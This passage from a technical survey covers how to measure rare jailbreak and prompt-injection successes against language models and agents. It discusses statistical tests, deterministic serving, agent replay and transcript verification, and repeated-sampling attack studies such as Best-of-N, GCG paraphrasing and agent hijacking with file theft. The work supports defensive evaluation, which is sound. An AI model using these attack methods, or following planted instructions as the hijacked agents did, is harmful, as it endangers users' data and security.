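Other recent uses also involve outcomes much more common than one in a thousand. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compares the success rates of two robot controllers, typically with 10 to 60 trials per setting. Its sequential test needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier ones, but the tester must set a maximum number of trials in advance. Hsu and Shekhar estimate a model's average score on a benchmark and use older models' answers to choose which questions to ask, though choosing at random sometimes worked better.

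*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the SPRT to agents and allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when the evidence is too weak for a pass or a fail. In tests of five models on three tasks, the SPRT cut the number of runs by 78%. These savings may not carry over to attacks with p = 0.001, where even a clean test needs thousands of runs. In one example, the paper gives an average of 34 runs for an agent whose pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, but its own formula gives about 54.

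### Comparing an attack before and after a fix

A thousand runs without a successful attack are weak evidence that a fix worked, since an attack that still succeeds with probability 0.001 per run would fail in all of them 37% of the time. The success rate before the fix is usually uncertain too, so the developer has to compare two estimates instead of comparing the new result with a known value.

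Fisher's exact test does this without the normal approximation. It takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how likely they are to fall at least this unevenly between the two versions if the fix changed nothing. When there is only one success in all the runs, it is equally likely to fall in any of them. With 1,000 old runs and m new ones, the chance that it falls among the old ones is

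1,000 / (1,000 + m).

If the new version also gets 1,000 runs, this one-sided p-value is 50%, so the test has shown nothing about the fix. Getting it down to 5% takes 19,000 clean runs. Better evidence from before the fix reduces that number sharply:

| Result before the fix | Clean runs needed after the fix |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 19,000 |
| 2 in 2,000 | 6,900 |
| 5 in 5,000 | 4,100 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 3,500 |

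The estimated rate is the same in every row, so a developer who still has the old version can save runs by testing it again before testing the new one. The old count should also leave out any success that made the tester stop.

If both versions get the same number of runs and the attack never succeeds against the new one, each success against the old one halves the p-value. Four successes give 6.3% and five give 3.1%. If the attack's success rate against the old version is p = 0.001, the developer needs about 6,700 runs of each version for an 80% chance of seeing at least five successes. This chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of the test.

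Turner and colleagues provide e-values for the same comparison, which let the developer stop at any time. Suppose the developer runs the old and new versions in pairs, starts with a stake of 1, and bets that the old rate is 0.001 and the new rate is zero. Each success against the old version roughly doubles the stake, and any success against the new version reduces it to zero. A pair in which both attempts fail barely changes the stake, so even thousands of such pairs are almost no evidence of a fix. The stake passes 20 at the fifth success against the old version, which takes 5,000 pairs on average. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, which used much higher rates, the average number of observations was close to what Fisher's test needs.

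Another benefit of alternating between versions is that both face the same server load, stored web pages and other conditions that might change during the test. Giving both runs in a pair the same random seed is a separate technique that depends on exact replay.

A partial fix takes far more runs to detect. For a change from p₁ to p₂, the approximate number of runs per version is

(z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

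where z_α and z_β are constants from the normal distribution that depend on the error rate and the power. For a halving from 0.001 to 0.0005 with 80% power, a two-sided 5% test uses 1.96 and 0.84 and needs about 47,000 runs per version. The developer would then expect about 47 successes before the fix and 24 after it. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs about 37,000. Fisher's exact test needs roughly a tenth more in either case.

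All these numbers assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless output in 2,000 as a success, a complete fix of an attack with p = 0.001 will appear to remove only two thirds of the successes.

### Testing many attacks at once

Developers often keep a regression suite, a set of known attacks that they rerun after every update. Suppose a suite holds 100 attacks with p = 0.001, and an attempted fix has changed none of them. If each attack is run 2,995 times, each test has a 5% chance of recording no successes, so about five of the 100 attacks will wrongly appear fixed.

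The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 100 attacks, each test must meet a 0.05% error rate instead of 5%, which takes about 7,600 clean runs per attack instead of 2,995. With 1,000 attacks, it takes about 9,900. The number of runs per attack grows slowly, but the total reaches about 760,000 for 100 attacks and 9.9 million for 1,000.

Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which is never less powerful than the plain Bonferroni correction. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of any false finding to 5%.

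A developer who wants only to claim that *every* attack in the suite is below 0.1% needs no correction. If that claim is false, at least one attack is at or above 0.1%, and that attack has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. However, if any attack fails its test, the developer must make no claim at all, even about the attacks that passed.

E-values make it simple to correct for testing many attacks when the runs arrive over time. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) is about limiting the chance of any false finding across a fixed set of hypotheses, including when the tester can stop at any time. In the simplest correction, the tester multiplies the threshold by the number of attacks, so 20 becomes 2,000 for a suite of 100. If the tester is looking for attacks that work more often than once in 10,000 runs and bets on a rate of 0.001, each success multiplies the stake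 by ten. An attack needs two successes within about 1,790 runs to reach 20, and four within about the same number to reach 2,000.

A developer can also multiply e-values from independent tests to combine the evidence on one attack from several test sessions. The average of several e-values is a valid e-value even if the tests are not independent. Averaging across a group of attacks can show that at least one works too often, but not which one.

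If a change affects many attacks, pooling their results reduces the number of runs needed to detect it. Suppose a developer runs each of 1,000 attacks ten times, and each attack has p = 0.001. The developer expects 10 successes in total. If the old average rate is known accurately, 16 or more successes indicate an increase at the 5% level, and the test has an 84% chance of detecting an update that doubles the average rate. Ten runs provide very little information about any one attack, unless an update makes it succeed almost every time.

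Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A suite that runs weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A developer can lower the false-alarm rate of each weekly test, or treat an alarm as a reason to collect new runs and judge the update only on those.

General-purpose tools for testing agents need different settings for rare attacks. AgentAssay reports a regression only if the observed change is statistically significant and larger than a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 10 percentage points, which Bhardwaj uses to illustrate costs, it would almost never report a rise in attack success from 0.1% to 5%. AgentAssay can also compare summaries of an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it used. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this comparison had 86% power, while counting passes and failures had none. It can show that an update changed the agent,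 but not whether a particular attack still works.

Cost may rule out the larger tests. Bhardwaj puts a complex agent run on a frontier model at $5 to $15. At that price, clearing one attack with 2,995 runs costs about $15,000 to $45,000, and detecting a halving of the success rate with 47,000 runs per version costs at least $470,000.

### Methods and numbers of runs

The figures below use a 5% error rate and an old success rate of 0.001 unless the table gives another value.

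| Question | Method | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate nearer 0.0001 or 0.001? | SPRT | About 4,200 on average at the low rate, 2,500 at the high rate |
| The same, with a preset number of runs | Fixed-size test; high rate if at least 3 successes | About 6,300 |
| Is the rate below 0.001? | Upper confidence bound after a preset number of runs | 2,995, all clean |
| The same, with freedom to stop at any time | E-value, betting on 0.0001 | 3,327 if all are clean |
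| What range of rates fits the results so far? | Confidence sequence with evenly spread bets | About 12,400 clean runs for an upper limit of 0.001 |
| Did the fix work, if the old result is 1 in 1,000? | One-sided Fisher exact test | 19,000 clean runs of the new version |
| Did the fix work, if the old version is still available? | One-sided Fisher exact test | About 6,700 per version for 80% power, if the fix is complete |
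| The same, with freedom to stop at any time | E-value for pairs of runs | About 5,000 pairs on average, if the fix is complete |
| Did the fix halve the rate? | Two-sided comparison of two rates | About 47,000 per version for 80% power |
| Which of 100 attacks are below 0.001? | Upper bounds with Bonferroni correction | About 7,600 clean runs per attack |
| Did an update double a suite's average rate? | Pooled count against a known average | 10,000 in total for 84% power |

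## Experiments on inference: when a run can be replayed exactly

Someone who controls a model's weights, random seed and serving software can reproduce a rare success token for token. Outside testers of hosted models usually can't, because the provider controls all three and may change them. An exact replay shows that the attack succeeded once and helps a developer find out why, but it doesn't show how often the attack works.

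### Seeds, rounding and server load

The sampler's random draws are the easiest source of variation to remove. A computer generates them from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. Most modern serving programs, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues explain in *DiFR* (2025), use a method known as Gumbel-Max. The sampler adds a random number g_i to each token's score z_i and picks the token with the largest

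z_i + T g_i,

where T is the temperature. The seed fixes every g_i, so if the scores are also the same, the sampler picks the same token.

The scores themselves can differ slightly between runs. Computers round after every addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives 1.0078. Starting with 1, then adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 separately, gives exactly 1 because each addition is rounded back down to 1.

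The order of these sums can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic on its GPUs, the chips that run most language models. Kernels split long sums among parts of the chip, and the fastest split depends on the batch size. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores when more people are using the server.

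This explanation comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He published in September 2025. The lab computed one row alone and then in a batch of 2,048, and the results differed. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical. This counts against the earlier explanation, given by many engineers including Yuan and colleagues, that results vary because of the order in which parallel parts of a GPU finish.

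The lab then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one of the kernels.

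The "New York City" answers show how an attack can succeed only rarely even at temperature 0. An attack that worked only after those words would have succeeded in 0.8% of runs, although a tester might expect it to work always or never. The runs might also not be independent, because the server's load affects which words the model produces. A tester who sends requests one at a time to an idle server may get the same text every time, in which case a thousand failures would provide no more evidence than one failure.

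Other users' requests can affect the output of some large models in a second way. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts of the network, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues note that when each expert has limited capacity, the experts that process one request can depend on the other requests in the batch. Batch-invariant kernels can't remove this dependence, because they fix only the order of additions.

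Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers typically had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations fell to zero on those problems and to small values on other tests.

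### How one token changes a long run

Rounding usually changes the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. In tests of five open models, *MarginGate* (2026) found that batching changed the chosen token at only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. Even so, if these changes were evenly spread across steps, half of all outputs would diverge within about 230 tokens at the lower rate and about 53 at the higher one.

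Once two runs differ, the model continues each from different text. In the two coding runs from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that split at token 94, one agent searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task. A similar difference could determine whether an agent opens an attacker's web page.

At ordinary temperatures, rounding makes replay difficult but probably has little effect on the success rate. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes the effect of rounding as a shift in the model's token probabilities. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the odds of "know" against "have" differed by about 13% between the two runs. A shift of that size at an attack's decisive token would raise the success rate p from 0.001 to about 0.0011. Detecting that change would take about a million runs under each condition.

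### Deterministic serving in 2026

Developers can now replay seeded runs of large open models exactly, even on a busy server. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school maths problems to two open models at temperature 0 under three levels of server load. With standard settings, the load changed the text of the answer to 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but changed the final answer to only 33 and 16, respectively. A rerun can therefore differ in its text from the original run and still reproduce an attack if the judge looks only at the outcome.

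Xin and colleagues also tested random sampling at temperature 1. They fixed the seeds, changed the other requests in the batch, and compared 512 outputs from each of three models. Every output stayed the same. A developer who uses such a system and records the seed of every run can later regenerate a single success out of 3,000.

Two widely used open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have deterministic modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta. The mode once required recent NVIDIA chips but now also supports AMD and Intel chips. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says that its mode supports random sampling, but Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used temperature 0 or top-p.

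Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. It keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes the settings that would otherwise vary with the batch.

Determinism slows a system less when only a few requests need it. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at normal speed, recomputes them in groups of fixed size and replaces any that differ. When one request in 11 needed determinism, the system's speed was within 3% of normal. *MarginGate* does less checking, and rechecked only 19% of steps in a test with Llama-3.1-8B. But in a test of 3,000 replayable runs, every request needs determinism. *CoRun* (2026) found that LLM-42 was slower in that situation than CoRun's own method, which pads every batch to a fixed size.

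None of these methods makes a run portable to any other machine. Detent's outputs match only for the same model, hardware arrangement, software version and kernel settings. Someone who wants to replay a run months later has to preserve all of these along with the seed.

### When the system changes between tests

A provider can change a hosted model, its system prompt or its safety filters without telling users. An attack may then fail in a retest because the system has changed. Even routine maintenance can change outputs. According to OpenAI's guide to its seed setting, the company may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year.

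Faults can also change a model's behaviour for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. At first, the company found users' complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Karvonen and colleagues report that one bug stopped the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens, and that some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Claude runs on three hardware platforms, so two users might be testing slightly different systems even on the same day.

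Such faults could affect rare attacks far more than ordinary answers. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that makes the sampler ignore the probabilities 1% of the time and choose evenly between the two most likely tokens. Suppose an attack depends on a single token that is the second most likely, with a probability of 0.001. The bug would raise its probability to

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006.

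The attack would now succeed six times as often, although the bug would force the second choice at only about one token in 200. For Qwen3-30B, the researchers' main test couldn't distinguish this bug from normal differences between GPU types, but versions of the test that gave more weight to rare large deviations could. If a developer fixed the bug before retesting the attack, the original report might look exaggerated.

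Agent platforms have even more parts that can change. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its hosted agents compact their earlier context in the background by default and added an optional setting that regularly reminds the model of the time. Either change alters the text a model reads, so it may also alter the chance that the model follows an attacker's instructions.

### Recording and replaying an agent

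To replay an agent's run, a developer needs a record of what the agent read as well as what it wrote, because web pages and search results change and files from earlier sessions disappear. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that running a tool again on changed data tests something different from giving the agent the old tool response.

A developer can avoid generating anything again by feeding the recorded model outputs and tool responses back into the agent's software. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for this to work:

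- The task, starting state, code and configuration stay the same.
- The agent's own code always does the same thing when it receives the same inputs.
- The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
- The software checks that each new request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded answer.

*Chronicle* (2026) tested this approach on six recorded agent failures. It replayed each one 20 times without calling the model, and every replay was identical to the original run. For the agent that mailed a private file after reading a planted web page, such a replay would show how the model's outputs led to the file being mailed, but not that the model really produced those outputs, because the replay takes them from the record.

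*PACE* (2026) separates replays of stored outputs from "live" replays, which call the model again, and labels the live ones as non-deterministic replications. It records the versions of the code, test data, agent software, target model and judge, as well as the seed and the prompts' fingerprints. When the model's provider doesn't offer exact replay, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures how often a new call leads to the same action as the recorded one. A fixed seed was enough for exact replay with a local model that handled one request at a time.

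The result also depends on what has to match. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of reconstructing failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps. The two methods differed greatly when the researchers required identical printed text, but most of the difference disappeared when they compared database changes and the task checker's verdict. When an attack steals a file, the final state matters more than the wording of the agent's messages. But even a matching final state can hide differences in memory that would affect the agent's next step.

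### Who can replay a reported success

Xin and colleagues write a model's output y as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B),

where x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights, D the hardware and software, T the kernel settings and B the state of the batch. A batch-invariant system gives the same y for every B. The other five still have to match, and few people control them all.

| Needed for exact replay | Operator of an open-weight model | Provider of a hosted model | Outside tester of a hosted model |
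|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and serving software | Yes | Yes, if it kept the old version | No |
| Seed | Yes, if recorded | Yes, if recorded | Sometimes, without a guarantee |
| Control over kernels and batches | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool responses | Yes, if recorded | Yes, if recorded | Yes, for tools the tester runs |

Outside testers once had slightly better access. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and said it would try to return the same output for the same seed. It also returned a fingerprint of the server configuration so that users could notice changes. According to its guide, outputs should be "mostly identical" when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which has offered the same setting, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs diverged at only a few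 token positions across thousands of requests sent to OpenAI's models with fixed seeds.

Even this limited control may be disappearing. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the older Chat Completions interface marked the parameter as deprecated and the newer Responses interface didn't offer it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now recommends Responses for new projects and warns that the available settings differ between models. A tester who finds a one-in-a-thousand success through an interface without a seed parameter can save the transcript but can't regenerate it. Only a provider that recorded the necessary data can try an exact replay.

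### Checking a transcript without generating it again

A provider that can't replay a run may still be able to check the transcript by giving the model the prompt and the reported output together. The model then computes the probability of each token in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues note is often three to five times as fast as generating the text.

The simplest score is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln P(token | earlier text) over the output. An unusually high score suggests the text came from another model or different settings. A token far outside the sampler's top-p cutoff is stronger evidence, since the sampler couldn't have produced it under the stated settings.

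Cross-entropy is a poor test of whether a rare success is real, because a real success, like a forged one, may contain a very unlikely token. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds ln 1000, or 6.9, to the total, which raises the per-token average for a 500-token answer by only 0.014. A forger could type the first word of a forbidden answer, let the model write the rest, and get the same score.

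If the provider knows the seed, it can use a much stronger test. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, recreates the random numbers g_i and works out which token the sampler should have picked. It then measures how far the reported token t fell short of the expected token e:

(z_e + T g_e) − (z_t + T g_t).

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same, which was true of more than 98% of tokens in honest outputs. With a wrong seed, mismatches became clear within 100 to 500 tokens. Cross-entropy needed about five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, such as a model compressed to save memory. An operator could also hide that kind of fault from cross-entropy by adjusting the temperature.

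An honest 500-token transcript should therefore have fewer than ten mismatches, most of them near ties. The forged first word would usually stand out as one large gap. If its true probability was 0.001 and the forger couldn't choose the seed, the word would match the expected token only once in a thousand forgeries. A forger who could try thousands of seeds might find one that produced the word, but that run would be a real success. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test forgeries of this kind, so a provider would first need to measure how large the gaps in honest transcripts can be.

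Token-DiFR requires the model's weights and the details of its sampler, so a provider can use it to check reports about its own closed model, but an outside tester can't. It also checks only the tokens the model generated. If a tester invented the web page that supposedly misled an agent, the model's response to that page could still pass. The provider would have to check the page separately, for example against the records of the tool that fetched it.

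### Why a replay doesn't give the success rate

A thousand exact replays of one success count as one observation. An attack that worked with the first seed tried replays as reliably as one that worked with one seed in a million. To estimate the success rate p, a tester has to use new seeds and count every failure. The transcript's probability can't replace this estimate, because it applies to one exact wording and the attack may succeed with many others.

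If an attack fails when its successful seed is rerun after a fix, that is also weak evidence that the fix worked. Changing the weights alters the token scores, so the new run may soon produce different tokens. Karvonen and colleagues often found that more than 95% of tokens still matched after minor changes to a model's configuration. At a 5% chance of a mismatch per token, about half of all runs would diverge within 14 tokens. If a run diverges before the token that decides whether the attack succeeds, its outcome is close to that of a run with a new seed. An attack with p = 0.001 would then fail about 99.9% of the time even if the fix had done nothing.

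Replay is more useful for finding the cause. A developer can return to the point where the run went wrong, change one part of the prompt or one tool response, and see whether the model still takes the same action. When the decisive token comes early, the developer can also compare its probability before and after a change to the weights, without sampling repeatedly until it appears.

Replay can also test a fix in the code around the model. Suppose the developer of the agent that mailed a private file adds a rule requiring the user's approval for every mail to a stranger. The method in *Chronicle* runs the new code on the recorded model outputs and tool responses. One replay can show whether the rule stops that mail, while testing a fix to the model itself would take thousands of new runs. The replay can't show whether the agent would find another way to send the file.

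## Repeated-sampling experiments: how success varies between prompts and runs

The chance that a model answers a harmful request varies greatly between requests and between wordings of the same request. An attack found by trying many wordings therefore tends to look weaker on a retest, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests and generated 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and used no jailbreak. A small language model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they generated one answer per request by greedy decoding (temperature 0).

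| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is ASR@N with N = 10,000. A request with p = 0.001 is almost certain to count toward it, and one with p = 0.0001 has a 63% chance. So roughly three quarters of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate of about one in 10,000 or more. If none of the 10,000 answers to a request was harmful, its success rate could still be as high as 0.03% by the rule of three.

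The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers. A request that gets a harmful answer 40% of the time at temperature 1 might get a refusal every time under greedy decoding, so some of the increase comes from requests whose success rate isn't low. But the number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as the researchers drew more answers, which only requests with low rates can explain. The extra answers also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 answers per request.

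A count like this is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so if its error rate is the same for every request, that rate can't be much above one in 50,000 on Olmo's answers. The other models write different text, and the judge may make more mistakes on it. In a similar test by Nguyen and colleagues, repeating unchanged requests produced an apparent success rate of 100% with a check for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge and about 42% in an informal manual review.

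None of the five models reasons before it answers, and each request was a single question with no conversation or tools. The percentages therefore can't be carried over to frontier models or agents.

### Rewording a request

Rewording a request slightly can change the success rate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused four biosecurity-related requests, leaving 309. The researchers estimated the success rate of every version for three models, using a method that needs far fewer runs than direct counting. The table gives their results for two requests picked at random.

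| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Most successful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

The smallest of these rates were too low to check by counting, and the highest of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate. For 100 of the requests, the researchers therefore generated 100 new answers to the original and to the top paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the effect was real, at least by the judge's labels.

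Someone reporting an attack may paraphrase the text to keep the report short or to avoid spreading it. Suppose the reporter found the wording in the table that succeeds in 28% of runs but sent the developer the original wording. Ten runs of the 28% wording would give the developer a 96% chance of reproducing the attack, but the original wording would need about 23 million runs for a 95% chance. The reporter should send the exact input, including spaces, capital letters and any earlier conversation. If the developer has only a paraphrase, failed runs provide almost no evidence about the text that worked.

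Changing a prompt can affect how often an attack succeeds, even if the words stay the same. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made 100 slightly different versions of each of up to 400 harmful requests and generated 300 answers to each version. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, and a smaller test altered individual characters. This design separates variation due to the request, the version and chance in a single run.

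Some requests were consistently more resistant than others. When Biroli repeated the test with 10,000 new versions of each request and one answer to each, the new measurements of resistance correlated with the originals at 0.85 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.96 for Qwen2.5-7B. Success rates also differed between versions of the same request. A simple formula applied to the model's internal state before it began its answer explained 69% of this variation in a separate set of data, which would not have been possible if the versions had differed only by chance.

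### Many answers to each attack text

Researchers have usually judged jailbreaks by a single answer. Many methods improve an attack text over hundreds of steps, then generate one greedy answer to test it. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran five such methods on four open models and 100 harmful requests, but instead sampled many answers at temperature 0.7.

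One of the methods, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters to add to the request. After 250 steps, the share of requests it broke was:

| Model | One answer per request | 50 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after it starts to comply | 4% | 52% |

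Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when one answer is sampled, but less safe when 50 are. One GCG step takes about as much computation as 92 answers, so sampling 50 answers adds about 0.2% to the computation needed for 250 steps. With the same total computation, replacing some steps with more answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

Beyer and colleagues also checked whether the texts improved during the search. They sampled 50 answers at each step and compared the results with those for the first text. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, a method called PAIR produced consistently better texts. For the other methods, a text that succeeds at step 200 may be no better than the earlier ones, and the success may simply come from having made 200 attempts.

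The absolute rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Without any attack text, Beyer and colleagues got at least one harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B for 46% of requests in 50 tries. Angell and colleagues, using the same model and the StrongREJECT judge, got one for only 11% in 100 tries. The two studies used different requests, and Angell and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75, while Beyer and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5. Beyer and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so their rates for particular attacks may not hold for larger models.

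### Repeated attempts against agents and frontier models

The evidence on agents comes mostly from prompt injection tests with far fewer attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking and other services. The testers used hidden instructions to try to make it carry out one of five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25.

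If every attack had a 57% chance on every attempt, 25 attempts would almost always include a success. The 20% that still failed must come from cases with a much lower success rate, or from attempts that tend to fail together. CAISI did find large differences between the five tasks, and stealing files had a low success rate.

Tests of newer models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that operates a computer through its screen, tested without additional safeguards.

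| Model tested | One attempt | More attempts | Expected with one equal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes independent attempts that all have the average success rate of a first attempt. The gap between this prediction and the measured rate grows with the number of attempts, because the easy cases tend to succeed early, leaving the hard ones. On Opus 4.5, about 44% of the cases that failed in all of the first ten attempts succeeded within the next 90. This matches what we would expect if each case had a success rate of about 0.65% per attempt, a seventh of the original average. A single-attempt rate therefore overstates how quickly a persistent attacker succeeds on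 the hardest cases.

The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. An attack that fails in 200 independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to 1.5%.

Recent models are more resistant. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external prompt injection benchmark. The figure given earlier for Claude Opus 5, 2.0% after 15 attempts, corresponds to an average success rate per attempt of about 0.13% if all the cases are about equally hard, but the average could be as high as 2.0% if attacks succeed every time on a few cases. At the low end, attacks on a current frontier model would succeed in close to one in a thousand attempts.

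All these figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, possibly with a different text each time, so they don't show how often a text that worked once would work again.

### How often successful prompts work again

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested repeated sampling on frontier models of the time. Their attack randomly changes a harmful request, such as by scrambling letters or switching capitals, and generates one answer to each version. It stops when an answer is harmful or after 10,000 versions. The attack got harmful answers to 89% of 159 requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending each request once, unchanged, got harmful answers to 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

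The researchers then took the prompts that had worked and ran each another 100 times. The average share of harmful answers was:

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

On every model, a single retry at temperature 1 would fail more often than succeed. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never, so few had a success rate near the average.

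These rates are still much higher than the search would suggest. On the Gemini models, 70% to 78% of the broken requests needed more than 100 versions, which suggests an average version of such a request worked about 1% of the time or less. Yet the versions that succeeded worked again about 15% of the time. The search had probably found some unusually effective versions and some that were just lucky.

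### Why attacks look weaker on a retest

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 prompts once each. Of these, 9,990 are weak, with p = 0.001, and 10 are strong, with p = 0.5. The tester can expect about 10 successes from the weak prompts and 5 from the strong ones. Two thirds of the 15 hits are therefore weak. If the tester retries each hit once, the expected number of successes is

10 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5,

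or about 17% of the hits. Every one of these prompts had a perfect record before the retry, one success in one run.

For any collection of prompts that a tester screens once each, the expected success rate on the retry is

Σ p_i² / Σ p_i = p̄ + Var(p) / p̄,

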